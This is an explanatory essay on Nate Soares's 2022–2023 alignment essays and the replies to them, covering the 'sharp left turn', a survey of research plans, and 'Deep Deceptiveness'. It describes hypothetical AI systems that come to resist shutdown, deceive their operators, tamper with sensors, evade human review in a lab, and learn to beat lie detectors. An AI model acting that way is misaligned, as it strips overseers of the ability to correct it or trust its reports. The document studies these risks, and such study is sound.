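# Nate Soares's 2022 and 2023 essays on alignment plans and AI company strategy

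## The essays and the premise they share

Nate Soares is an American AI safety researcher who worked as a software engineer at Google before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2014. He was MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023 and then became its president. MIRI is a small nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it was among the first organisations to work on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including in situations unlike its training.

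In 2022 and 2023 Soares published a series of essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many alignment researchers post. He argued that most alignment research, and the plans of the leading AI companies, left untouched the part of the problem he expected to be fatal. Five essays carry most of the case:

- 15 June 2022, *A central AI alignment problem*: why might an AI that behaves well in training stop behaving well once it becomes far more capable?
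- 12 July 2022, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*: does anyone's research address that?
- 27 July 2022, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*: how probable is disaster, and how many things have to go right to avoid it?
- 3 March 2023, *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*: is the company's published strategy adequate?
- 21 March 2023, *Deep Deceptiveness*: can training stop an AI from deceiving people?

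All five essays concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for Soares means AI general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without training on each one. The June essay supplies the premise for the rest. It is short and a little rough. Soares cut it from a longer draft, and his colleague Rob Bensinger rearranged and posted it while Soares was travelling, reasoning that it was better than nothing.

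### Why capabilities would outrun alignment

The premise is that capabilities generalise better than alignment. An ability generalises if it keeps working on problems unlike those in training. Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities generalise so far that it could threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". The AI would not need to practise its most impressive feats first, just as humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. He predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over with its skills.

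The argument begins with how a system acquires skills. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. Different training tasks reward the same habits of thought, such as forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where a few simple laws underlie countless facts about bags of apples. He describes good thinking as an "attractor well", a low point into which systems slide from many starting places. Yudkowsky had made a similar case in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky argues that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions and training then corrects whatever produced them.

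Nothing corrects a system's goals in this way. Soares writes that the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system is trying to achieve. A system that plans well can do so for almost any goal. Two systems with different goals may also act identically on every case in training. Their training error is then the same, so gradient descent doesn't favor the one its makers wanted.

The argument so far would only make alignment a matter of luck, but Soares also says that growing competence weakens whatever limits the developers have trained in. Suppose a lab has trained a system to accept being switched off. For nearly any goal, the system will achieve more if it stays on. Once it reasons well enough to recognize this, its own planning will compete with the trained reflex. Soares expects the planning to override the reflex unless somebody finds a technical way to prevent it. None of this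 depends on an AI rewriting its own code. He points out that humans outstrip the other animals without understanding or controlling the workings of their own minds.

His main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes according to inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an animal's genes spread, counting the copies in its relatives. The apes had no concept of fitness, so they could not reason about it. They ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings that was enough to spread their genes. Humans do have the concept and could now eat and reproduce by explicitly calculating their fitness, but they have shown no interest in doing so and have invented condoms. Their ability to reason got them to the moon, while the link between their desires and genetic fitness, which had long seemed dependable, weakened.

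The other illustration is an imaginary lab called OpenMind. Its researchers put their AI systems through many video games and simulated worlds, and find that they can train a system to pursue an objective described in plain English. They train it to let certain "operator" characters remove it from a game. They train it not to strip-mine in Minecraft, so that it will learn to keep its impact low. It answers moral dilemmas as well as anything else. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy and that they got lucky.

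OpenMind had trained the system to permit shutdown, and had used the same sort of training to correct a reasoning error, a tendency to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely. The correction lasts, but the training to permit shutdown fails, and the system starts wanting to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps. In Soares's account, the results differ because a better thinker would have dropped the reasoning error anyway, but has no comparable reason to keep permitting shutdown.

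Two problems follow: pointing a very capable system at an objective its developers choose, and making it *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem" combines them. The task is to get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability, getting strawberries rather than some other outcome shows that the developers can direct the system, and stopping afterward shows that it is corrigible. One commenter on the essay thought the example misleading because an AI that cared about people might well refuse to stand idle while they died, so the strawberry task could be harder than the alignment problem humanity actually has to solve.

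Despite all this, Soares thinks alignment is a fairly ordinary problem. He counts the belief that he finds it extraordinarily difficult among his "least favorite misconceptions". He compares solving alignment to mastering a scientific field, which people have done many times. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but people can observe a mind from the inside. The one unusual handicap he sees is that humanity probably has to understand general intelligence before it has worked with it for long. His standard of success is also modest. He calls attempts at provable safety "silly", and would count an AGI as "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

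Soares thinks it is harder to work out how to aim an AGI at all than to choose the right values to aim it at. He would give the first AGI a simple, limited task that ends the immediate danger. He is discouraged because, he writes, "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", and he defends that judgment of the field in the July survey.

### Is evolution the right comparison?

The best-known attack on the analogy is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published on 11 April 2023 by Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. Pope (2023) argued that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks.

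In most species, an animal passes on its genes but almost nothing of what it learned. Pope roughly estimated that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, keeping even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned would make culture about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On this view, humans rose suddenly because culture removed this bottleneck. AI developers have no bottleneck of that size to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete.

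Pope also objected to the birth-control example. He argued that evolution shaped only a learning process and a set of built-in rewards, and that each person's values then formed over a lifetime. Soares needs the example to show a single trained system going wrong in a new setting, but a human on the savannah and a human in a modern city are two different training runs. Pope would look for evidence about how training produces values in how a child's experience turns into an adult's values.

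Byrnes concedes much of this but is still worried. He agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, and replaces it with a story about a demigod named Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev gives humans a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests a few groups in Africa, is satisfied, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to find people taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, and exploring video-game worlds with the curiosity she had meant for the local landscape. Their brains have hardly changed, but their inventions have changed their circumstances so much that the drives she designed now produce behaviour she never saw in testing.

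The story survives Pope's objection because Ev does what Pope says a developer does, in that she designs the learning process and the rewards, and values form from there. Byrnes acknowledges that the story is weaker in another respect, because Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch an AI as it learns.

Other critics doubt that the human case went badly. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people have not gone extinct and that most still want children. People also still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did. Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they choose the training data and can fill it with the behaviour they want to see later. Byrnes replies that judging the outcome a success or a failure is arbitrary. If future humans swapped DNA for a sturdier molecule, whether Ev would be pleased or appalled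 would depend on what she wanted, and there is no fact about that because she is fictional.

That seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments. Evolution had no intentions that humans could betray, so we cannot infer from human history how much betrayal to expect from an AI. The point about training data is stronger, at least while a system's situation resembles that data. But Soares fears options that appear in no data because the AI has just invented them.

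Some of the optimists reverse the premise. Byrnes attributes to Pope and to Beren Millidge the view that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities, because it is easier to know what one wants than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. On this view, an AI that had absorbed human preferences could likewise apply them to technologies not yet invented. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI already cares about those preferences in a way that will survive radical changes in its ideas and options. The optimists' case is fairly strong if people stay involved at each step, because they can restate what they want as things change, but it weakens as the AI does more of its thinking alone.

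### Where the sudden gains would come from

The premise is also weak on the turn itself, which Soares admits he is "flatly summarizing" instead of arguing for. When people tell him that a larger organisation would have a slightly weaker AI first and could keep a newcomer in check, he answers that the arrival of humans caused a sharp break in the record, since humans with their machines far exceed other animals in speed, altitude and cargo. He mentions a few counterarguments, including that culture alone explains the break, but does not pursue them.

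In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), then all at DeepMind, made the idea easier to examine by splitting it into claims that can be true or false separately. The main claims are that an AI's capabilities generalise to many domains, that alignment techniques which worked earlier fail during the transition, and that people cannot step in, either because the transition is too fast or because they see the problem but cannot fix it in time. The researchers marked two further claims as optional, that capabilities in every domain generalise together and that they do so abruptly, so a left turn need not be very sharp to be dangerous.

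They also proposed ways it could happen, most of which involve a system improving by some means other than gradient descent. It might write documents for its own later use, search for better ways to prompt itself, or build up a memory that reaches a critical size. Soares relies on the same possibility in his July survey, where he compares it to human knowledge accumulating in textbooks while the genome stayed much the same. This possibility matters because many safety proposals depend on catching bad behaviour and training it away. If the new abilities did not come from training, further training may be a slow and clumsy way to correct what the system does with them.

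Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied to the survey that he did not expect this scenario. He granted that if it happened, the approaches he favoured would help little unless they succeeded wildly. As he understood Soares, the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is roughly one natural structure for capability, which almost any AGI would end up with, and the second is that a system that is muddled throughout will at some point develop clean capabilities while its alignment stays muddled. Shah doubted that the structure was so fixed, and thought it plausible that closer oversight during training would change it.

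A reader of the June essay had objected to the same point with an analogy. Someone who knew before the industrial revolution that matter and energy are equivalent might have predicted that people who learned to harness enormous energy would soon make enormous amounts of matter. The prediction would have failed despite the sound theory, because making even a little matter takes so much energy. Similarly, thinking accurately and pursuing goals single-mindedly might share a logical structure but emerge decades apart. An AI could then be a superb scientist well before it had any strong drive to resist shutdown. The essay doesn't answer this objection, which seems the most damaging one because the whole timetable of the left turn depends on the two emerging close together.

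Pope also thought fast progress was possible, but through routes that developers could study in advance: AI systems contributing to AI research or collecting their own training data. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as more efficient number formats and better rules for sizing a model. He expected that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. His list is decent evidence that alignment methods survive ordinary engineering progress, though Soares would say that all of this evidence comes from before the sharp left turn.

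Byrnes thinks Pope explains how culture spreads ideas but says little about how good ones are selected. In Byrnes's view, scientific progress requires a supply of ideas, a way to select the good ones, and the ability to keep building on those that survive. Mathematicians built their subject without proof-checking software by developing a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improved with use. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models could not carry out this whole cycle on their own to any significant degree, mainly because what they worked out during a task did not accumulate. He sees the left turn as the change from systems that cannot do this on their own to systems that can. He would bet that it takes longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years.

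### Could anything prove the premise wrong?

In a footnote, Soares anticipates the objection that he will keep believing alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. He answers by saying in advance that he would not change his mind if language models handled moral questions as well as other questions. He notes that chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this is no reason to think an enhanced chimp would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He expects scores on alignment tests to rise before the sharp left turn and to create false confidence.

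Soares says that a real technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a left turn. He describes these only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds. A full superintelligence that had made no such turn would settle the question, but too late to be useful. He concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, and he calls this inconvenient.

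The premise is therefore falsifiable in principle, but a weaker form of the objection holds. Nobody else can check a threshold that Soares will recognise only when he sees it, and because he has discounted good behaviour in advance, few observations would count against his forecast. The separate claims that Krakovna and colleagues drew out are more useful here because some of them can be tested on existing systems. For example, researchers can check whether trained-in limits hold when an agent works for days from its own notes.

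Some people find the pace of AI progress reassuring. A reader of Byrnes's review argued that each new model would be only slightly better than the last, so methods that worked on one would work on the next. The reader cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. The estimate covers only hardware, and better algorithms add to the gains from hardware. The reader acknowledged that a large algorithmic advance, or AI systems improving themselves, could undermine the argument.

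Even an exact record of how fast capability grows would not settle the premise, because Soares's claim is about the gap between capability and alignment. Capability could climb steadily and still pass the point at which a system understands that shutdown would defeat its purposes, or it could jump while alignment kept up. No one could have predicted nuclear weapons from a chart of human brain size, which has barely changed in 100,000 years. Byrnes told the same reader that observing today's models could not resolve the dispute, since on his account the left turn has not begun. The reader answered that he would be surprised to see a left turn with no warning at all where progress is continuous.

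## A survey of research plans and the replies to it

In the July 2022 survey, Soares takes the sharp left turn as given and asks who is working on it. He goes through about fifteen lines of research, mostly in short dialogues with an "imaginary" version of the researcher. He asks roughly the same question about each: if the plan succeeded on its own terms, would people know how to keep an AGI aimed at a goal of their choosing, even after its abilities had leapt far beyond its training? A plan can pass this test even if it is unlikely to work, and Soares is doubtful about the prospects of nearly every project he praises.

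Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals, or reducing them to stupider versions. He said that solving the left turn would be necessary but not sufficient, and that everyone he criticised deserved credit for trying. He had shown a few of the dialogues to the people in them, but skipped this step for most of the dialogues because it was delaying publication.

### The diamond example

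The strawberry task combined two problems, directing an AI and getting it to stop. The survey considers only the first, using the example of an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This AI never has to stop or accept correction, and its goal is easy to define because diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Soares thinks nobody has much idea how to build even this. Developers could train a system until it was good at making diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects it would pursue something else after the left turn. Nobody should want a diamond maximiser, but a lab that could reliably build one would know how to direct a very capable system at a goal the lab had chosen, which he would count as an enormous advance.

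He uses the example against a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, which he associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, a co-author of a paper on the subject. The operators of a truthful AI could just ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares replies that truthfulness is a harder target than diamond. Developers defining it would have to specify which ways of translating the AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the AI may honestly leave out. The definition also depends on what the operators are thinking. He reduces the proposal to "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved". To make progress, its supporters would need a reason to expect truthfulness to survive the left turn better than other good traits do. Soares had seen Cotton-Barratt offer such a reason only when prompted, during an argument in person.

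One reader wondered whether truth is so complicated, since philosophers can state a simple rule for it, under which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But that rule covers single sentences, and the difficulty Soares describes is mostly with communication, where a true sentence can still mislead.

Another reader questioned whether diamond is a fair test, since the way to keep an AI aimed may depend on what it is aimed at. A method that works by learning values from people could succeed with human values and be useless for diamond, except indirectly, by running the whole process again with a different target. Some work that addresses the hard part would then fail the diamond test.

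### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. It was the main project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans regardless of what is happening. The overseers would not see the tampering because they see only the pictures, even though the model has the information that would reveal it.

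ARC hoped to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions the systems propose. According to an answer posted under *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, this would be ordinary training from human feedback if the overseers knew everything the model knew. ELK is for cases where the model knows something the overseers don't.

In Soares's version, developers train a second system, the "ELK head", alongside the main one. It reads out the main system's knowledge and flags when that system starts to consider deception. A third system then uses the readout to elicit the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can correct it.

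His first objection is that the newest abilities may not have come from gradient descent, so exposing the bad behaviour to gradient descent may not be enough to remove it.

The second objection is that the ELK head may stop understanding the main system. Soares imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and see that the animals eat out of hunger, and they plan to fix this once the animals are clever enough to understand reproductive fitness. Then one primate invents a language and takes up abstract mathematics, and the scanning tools can't decode its thoughts. An ELK head could fail in the same way just as the AI became dangerous. An ELK head that did keep up would have to be extremely capable itself, perhaps after a left turn of its own. Somebody would then have to keep it honest too, which Soares thinks returns the plan to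 the problem truthful AI started with.

Ben West, a reader, pointed out that neuroscientists learn a lot about human brains from animals, and asked whether Soares thought such work was useless. Rob Bensinger, who had helped write the survey, said that was too strong. He thought that really mastering how GPT-3 reasons would be worth something, but that researchers mostly weren't trying to do it. He added that they would have much less time to understand the new kind of mind once it existed.

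### The other verdicts

Soares finds the same assumption, that abilities come from training, in a view he attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. On this view, the AI learns from each training step both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so developers with a perfect measure of good outcomes could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that an AI could gain many of its abilities outside training without also becoming aligned. A commenter thought the order of events mattered, because developers have more chance to steer a system that is already planning ahead while most of its gains still come from gradient descent than one that learns mainly on its own.

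Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, had suggested in conversation that the field needs a training method that produces capable and aligned AIs, and could then publish that method for everyone to use. Soares says this assumes a solution and adds two requirements, that the method work every time and that it become popular.

Soares treats Eric Drexler's proposal differently, granting that it tries to avoid the problem and doesn't pretend to solve it. Drexler proposes dividing AI into separate services, each useful for part of a task and none pursuing long-range goals of its own. Soares expects that such services would either be too weak to matter or contain an AGI somewhere among them. He also expects that somebody else's undivided system would end the world before people using the divided ones could save it. He regards political coordination as another attempt to avoid the problem.

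The plans Soares likes best try to make minds understandable enough that people can direct them at a chosen goal. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, works on "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that very different minds end up with similar ones. If that is right, people might find a concept such as "diamond" inside an alien mind and still recognise it after the mind changes how it understands the world. Soares doesn't believe the hypothesis in the form the plan needs, but agrees that success would solve a big part of the problem. Michael Cohen, another researcher, was more pessimistic. He thought people would also need to know the formats in which a mind stores its concepts, and that there could be very many equally natural formats.

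Soares also approves of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, two theorists whom MIRI supported, because they study confusing aspects of thought. He guesses that such work would take a century at the previous decade's pace. He had tried it himself for a few years and failed. He says it is no coincidence that he rates MIRI's researchers well, since MIRI funded or offered to fund almost everyone whose work he saw the way he sees Kosoy's and Garrabrant's.

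He endorses interpretability, research that tries to read what a network is computing from its internal activity, but thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions:

- the tools still work on difficult concepts in an AGI that has been through the left turn;
- that AGI happens to have a design that makes it easy to aim;
- the tools give people such a deep understanding of it that they can do the aiming.

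He is sceptical of all three. He expects interpretability to make some other plan work better, and he thought researchers in 2022 had set themselves much easier targets.

Soares ended by counting about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack part of the problem, one or two others that might, two that could add a little safety, and at least nine that assume the problem away or try to avoid it. This was slightly better than he had expected, but he thought the large majority of working hours went to work that did not attack the problem, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". A hundred fairly independent attempts by two hundred people would have encouraged him, even if he doubted every one.

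### Christiano asks for a concrete case

Christiano wrote the most substantial reply. He thought the survey's remarks on ELK were mostly too vague to answer. He began by arguing that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those, even if they suspect there are others. At ARC, he and his colleagues would write down a specific way a model's abilities might extend far outside training, such as by having an accurate causal model of the world, reasoning through long chains of valid deductions, or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. They then asked whether a proposed alignment method would extend as far as those abilities, and added any gap to their list of problems.

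Christiano took the first objection to ELK seriously and listed four ways in which abilities might arise without coming directly from gradient descent. A model might search internally for good hypotheses or policies. Patterns of thought inside it might compete, and those that gain influence might take over whether or not anyone expected them to work well. The model might reason about how to think better, or it might use new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own. Christiano regarded some of these as real problems but none as fatal. For example, he thought aligning an internal search was much like aligning the training process, but harder because developers must get training to do the job for them.

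He relied partly on the model itself to keep it aligned as it redesigned its own thinking. If developers had succeeded in aligning it up to that point, it would want to stay aligned and would work on the problem too, as future humans would. Soares would be unlikely to accept that, because he expects the system to have only looked aligned until then. The disagreement then depends on whether developers could tell in time if the system was really aligned.

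Christiano answered the second objection by describing how ARC thought about its "reporter", the part that states what the model knows. ARC supposed that there was a good reporter before a single step of gradient descent, and asked how to find a good one after that step. Christiano saw no need to picture a separate AI struggling to decode an alien mind. He said that Soares was either predicting that ELK might prove unsolvable or repeating the first objection.

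Wentworth objected to the method itself, which he thought assumes that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem isn't the hard part. Researchers often run into the same sort of obstacle in many plans before they can say exactly what it is. He thought they should study that obstacle and mostly ignore plans that don't address it. He compared refusing to count evidence until somebody can formalise it to having no opinion on an updated covid vaccine until a phase-3 trial is finished. He also worried that ARC's approach would overlook anything nobody had yet imagined.

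Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant giving examples of a difficulty and of the approaches it defeats, not being formal. If people had studied many plausible plans, watched them fail and then invented the term "sharp left turn" for what the failures had in common, he would have agreed with Wentworth. But he said existing plans failed for more basic reasons, such as deception or a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours. He knew of no plan that overcame those difficulties but failed at a sharp left turn. To him, Soares resembled a sceptic who tells a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

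Wentworth replied, "This was a good reply, I basically buy it," but elsewhere in the thread he maintained that Christiano was ignoring a useful kind of evidence.

Christiano seems right about what to work on, since it is hard to make progress on an obstacle when nobody can give an example of it. His argument is weaker as a reason to think the left turn won't happen. If the difficulty appears only in systems more capable than any yet built, today's failed plans wouldn't contain examples of it.

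Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Soares's view roughly 20 percent credence. Soares had written an imaginary spokesman for Ngo and Rohin Shah who didn't see why anyone was worried. Ngo replied that he was worried for the same reasons as Soares, but didn't see why Soares was so confident. He thought unforeseen ideas might help, and that a left turn might come only when AI was well past human level, which would leave more room to act. He still wanted more people to prepare for the case where alignment is hard. Shah, who didn't expect a left turn, summed up his plan as making oversight as strong as possible, so that it catches problems in an AI's reasoning as well as in its results.

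### Complaints of misrepresentation

Cotton-Barratt liked Soares's essays but rejected the charge of missing the point, saying that Truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He hoped that norms of truthfulness would help society deal with problems like alignment, and that the topic would attract talented people who weren't already working on it. He avoided the hard part because he couldn't see it clearly and feared that tackling it directly would produce work he later judged irrelevant. The alignment appendix's main author agreed, and suspected that Soares had also mistaken Hubinger's remark about how to spread a solution for a proposal to find one.

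An ELK researcher made a similar correction, saying that ARC wanted an AI to answer a narrow set of questions, enough to judge whether an action's consequences would be good. ARC did not expect to ask the AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. The researcher also classed ELK as work on *outer* alignment, which means finding something safe to reward in training. The left turn was mostly a problem of *inner* alignment, which means getting the system to adopt it as its goal. The researcher added that powerful systems could be catastrophic even without a left turn if developers rewarded the wrong thing. According to another reply in the thread, the left turn still mattered to ELK, because a reporter might be accurate on questions humans can check and fail on those they can't.

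Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman were the only researchers Soares quoted directly, which he did at their request. Their company worked on "concept extrapolation", which tries to make an AI's goal change appropriately when its understanding of the world changes. In their test, a classifier was trained on pictures of faces whose expressions always matched the word written on them. It was then shown smiling faces with "SAD" written on them, and had to detect that its training labels could have referred to either the expression or the word. Soares took the main idea to be that the AI should ask people about ambiguous data, which he thought sensible but shallow. Armstrong replied that asking was a minor part of the method, and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down.

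One critic said he would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, because quotations protect readers even when a writer misunderstands an opponent. A reader defended Soares's method, arguing that checking every description in such a broad survey would take too much work, that Soares was open about the survey's limits, and that the people described could correct it in the comments. That reader had skimmed the comments and noticed no clear case of misrepresentation, but there were several. Wentworth, too, said that Soares was wrong about how Wentworth spent most of his time.

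These corrections make the survey a less reliable guide to what researchers believed, but they do less to weaken its main claim, which was about where the effort was going. Cotton-Barratt and Shah both said they weren't working on the problem Soares had in mind, but they gave reasons, so he was wrong to imply that they had overlooked it.

The complaint about Drexler is more serious. One commenter said that if MIRI turned out to have made the field more confused, its "ongoing strawmanning" of Drexler would be one of the most likely explanations. Another argued that people could build very useful AI without getting near a left turn. The survey contains little to counter that argument beyond a prediction about who would get there first. It also leaves out some work, including Cohen's design for an agent that, on certain assumptions, provably wouldn't try to kill everyone if one setting were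 high enough. Cohen was baffled that nobody discussed the design, though he admitted that it was far too demanding to run as it stood.

### Where the agendas stand

According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler in his recent work still resists treating advanced AI as a set of independent agents, and looks for ways to change incentives so that developers and governments favour broadly beneficial outcomes. According to the same essay, he leaves open when people might want agents anyway, and how a world full of very capable AI could go wrong. These gaps are similar to the one Soares pointed out, since a few undivided systems would be enough to make the plan fail.

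Wentworth moved closer to Soares's view of the field. In December 2024 he published *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, in which he complains that most researchers choose tractable problems over the ones that matter.

Training has gone better than a pessimist might have guessed, at least on the surface. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, is quite positive about the alignment of current models but expresses great worry about later ones. According to the essay, the field can succeed if it only has to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, but the real problem may well be harder.

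## Why training an AI not to deceive might fail

Researchers at some of the big AI companies had suggested to Soares that they could just train an AI not to deceive people, and that this had a decent chance of working. He responded in March 2023 with *Deep Deceptiveness*. He didn't think deception was the centre of the alignment problem, but he wrote about it because people were proposing to train it away, and because he thought the reasons this could fail applied to other bad behaviour too.

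Soares called the essay a partial answer to a challenge MIRI had issued in late 2022 about OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI planned to train its systems with human feedback, and to train AI assistants to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. It eventually wanted a system aligned well enough to take over almost all alignment research, while humans reviewed the results. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, but Rob Bensinger, writing for MIRI, praised OpenAI for publishing one at all and urged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. He also asked readers to write their own critiques of OpenAI's plan first, hoping that Yudkowsky and Soares would then have nothing to add.

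### The argument

The essay is mostly a story, but the argument underneath it has four premises:

1. Deceiving the operators would sometimes help the system reach its goal. This is a fact about the world, and it holds even if nothing in the system is deceitful by nature.
2. Competence consists of general habits of thought that find useful facts and take advantage of them.
3. Training against deception produces an aversion to the forms that deception took in training.
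4. Developers can't train away the general habits without losing the competence.

Soares concludes that as a system gets better at combining its habits, some new combination will have a deceptive result without triggering its trained aversion to deception.

Soares tells a story about an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by humans and has learned to shut down any thought of deceiving them. Human review delays some of its requests, and the AI treats the delay as one more technical obstacle. Using habits that worked well on harmless problems, it arrives at a plan that evades the review, without ever having a thought that its training taught it to avoid. Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI systems to think in much stranger ways, but he argues that any set of mental tools good enough for hard engineering will have a similar weakness.

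Although gradient descent changes a network in small steps, an AI may become deceptive too suddenly for developers to catch the deception while it is still slight. Soares argues this in *Truth and advantage*, a note he wrote to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He imagines developers who don't want their AI to find out that the Earth is round. While the AI is weak, they can feed it the writings of flat-earthers. But it also gradually learns about shadows, trigonometry and the map of Egypt, each of which looks harmless. Once it knows all three, it can suddenly calculate the Earth's circumference, as Eratosthenes did from shadows in Alexandria and Syene. The developers can't forbid trigonometry, because the AI needs it for other things.

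Developers might instead let the AI know that the Earth is round and train it never to use the fact. Soares responds with the example of Paul Tibbets, the pilot who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother presumably taught him not to hurt people, and hardly anyone could bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one at a time, but that aversion did not stop him from releasing the bomb.

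The step from knowing a fact to exploiting it is the weakest part of the argument. Soares says he is asserting it "without much defense". An intelligent system will almost certainly learn that lying is sometimes useful, as every adult does. But many intelligent adults rarely act on this knowledge. Whether an AI would act on it depends on its other goals, which the first two premises don't specify.

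### What the argument adds to older worries

Soares describes two better-known ways that training against deception can fail. The first is that developers who can't read an AI's thoughts can penalise only the deception they see in its output. The second is that if they can read its thoughts and penalise the deception they find there, they may teach the AI to think in ways their tools can't read. He considers both obstacles real, but raises a third that would remain even if the tools worked perfectly, because there might be no recognisably deceptive thought for them to find.

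Researchers can already study hidden deception. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, examines the use of a lie detector during training. Models became more honest if the detector caught a high share of lies, if they learned from answers collected beforehand instead of their own fresh attempts, and if a strong penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Under other conditions, they could learn to evade the detector. So this failure looks avoidable at least sometimes, but only for lies the detector can recognise.

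Soares sees two ways to solve the problem he raises. Developers could build an AI that really wouldn't serve its goals by deceiving its operators, however hard it thought about the question. He thinks this is as hard as solving alignment outright. Alternatively, they could build an AI that happens never to combine its habits in a way that lets it notice and exploit the usefulness of deception. He believes the company researchers were hoping for this, and he doesn't call it impossible. But he thinks they would have to understand the AI's mind far better than they expected to. They would probably need to approve the subjects it thinks about, have it flag any clever new combination that suddenly raises its chance of success, and employ many competent people to review what it flags.

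### Could an AI want to be honest?

In the comments, Steven Byrnes agreed that the AI in the story was doomed, but he blamed the way Soares had set up the story. That AI applies all its intelligence to engineering and none to honesty, which is only a reflex. Byrnes imagined an AI that also wanted to be honest and, on reflection, was glad that it did. It would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and count finding one in time as a success, so its honesty would improve along with its engineering.

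A critic in the thread doubted that an AI's desire not to deceive would last. The critic argued that the AI would notice this desire getting in the way of its other goals and would probably treat it as an obstacle. Byrnes agreed that this could happen but not that it had to, and offered a small mathematical example.

Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide between two things it wants, A and B, and it maximises log A + log B. If A gets a share *a*, then B gets 1 − *a*. The total is highest when 1/*a* = 1/(1 − *a*), so the agent gives half to each. With natural logarithms, the even split scores about −1.39, while giving nine tenths to A scores about −2.41. The agent also has no reason to remove its desire for B. If it cared only about A, it would give B nothing, which is the worst outcome by its present standards because log B falls without limit as B approaches zero.

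Two competing desires can therefore coexist stably in a rational agent, which is all Byrnes wanted to show. The example does not show whether training would produce such an agent. It is also a slightly worrying model of honesty, because an agent that weighs honesty against engineering will sometimes decide to lie, whereas developers would want honesty to work more like a veto.

The critic's stronger point was that "avoid deception" is a harder target than a concrete engineering goal, because it rules out an enormous and poorly defined range of actions instead of describing one outcome. The critic expected developers to reward engineering success and penalize whatever signs of deception they had thought of. The engineering goal would then shape how the system plans, but the penalties would only give it reflexive aversions, which it would probably lose once it reflected on them.

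Another reader answered that nobody can define poetry either, yet language models learned to write it. The critic replied that models picked up poetry while learning to predict text, and that a mistake about what counts as a poem does no harm, whereas a small mistake about what counts as deception could be disastrous in a very capable system. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the critic's original one. If AI systems can learn the central cases of deception, the question is how well they handle the unusual ones.

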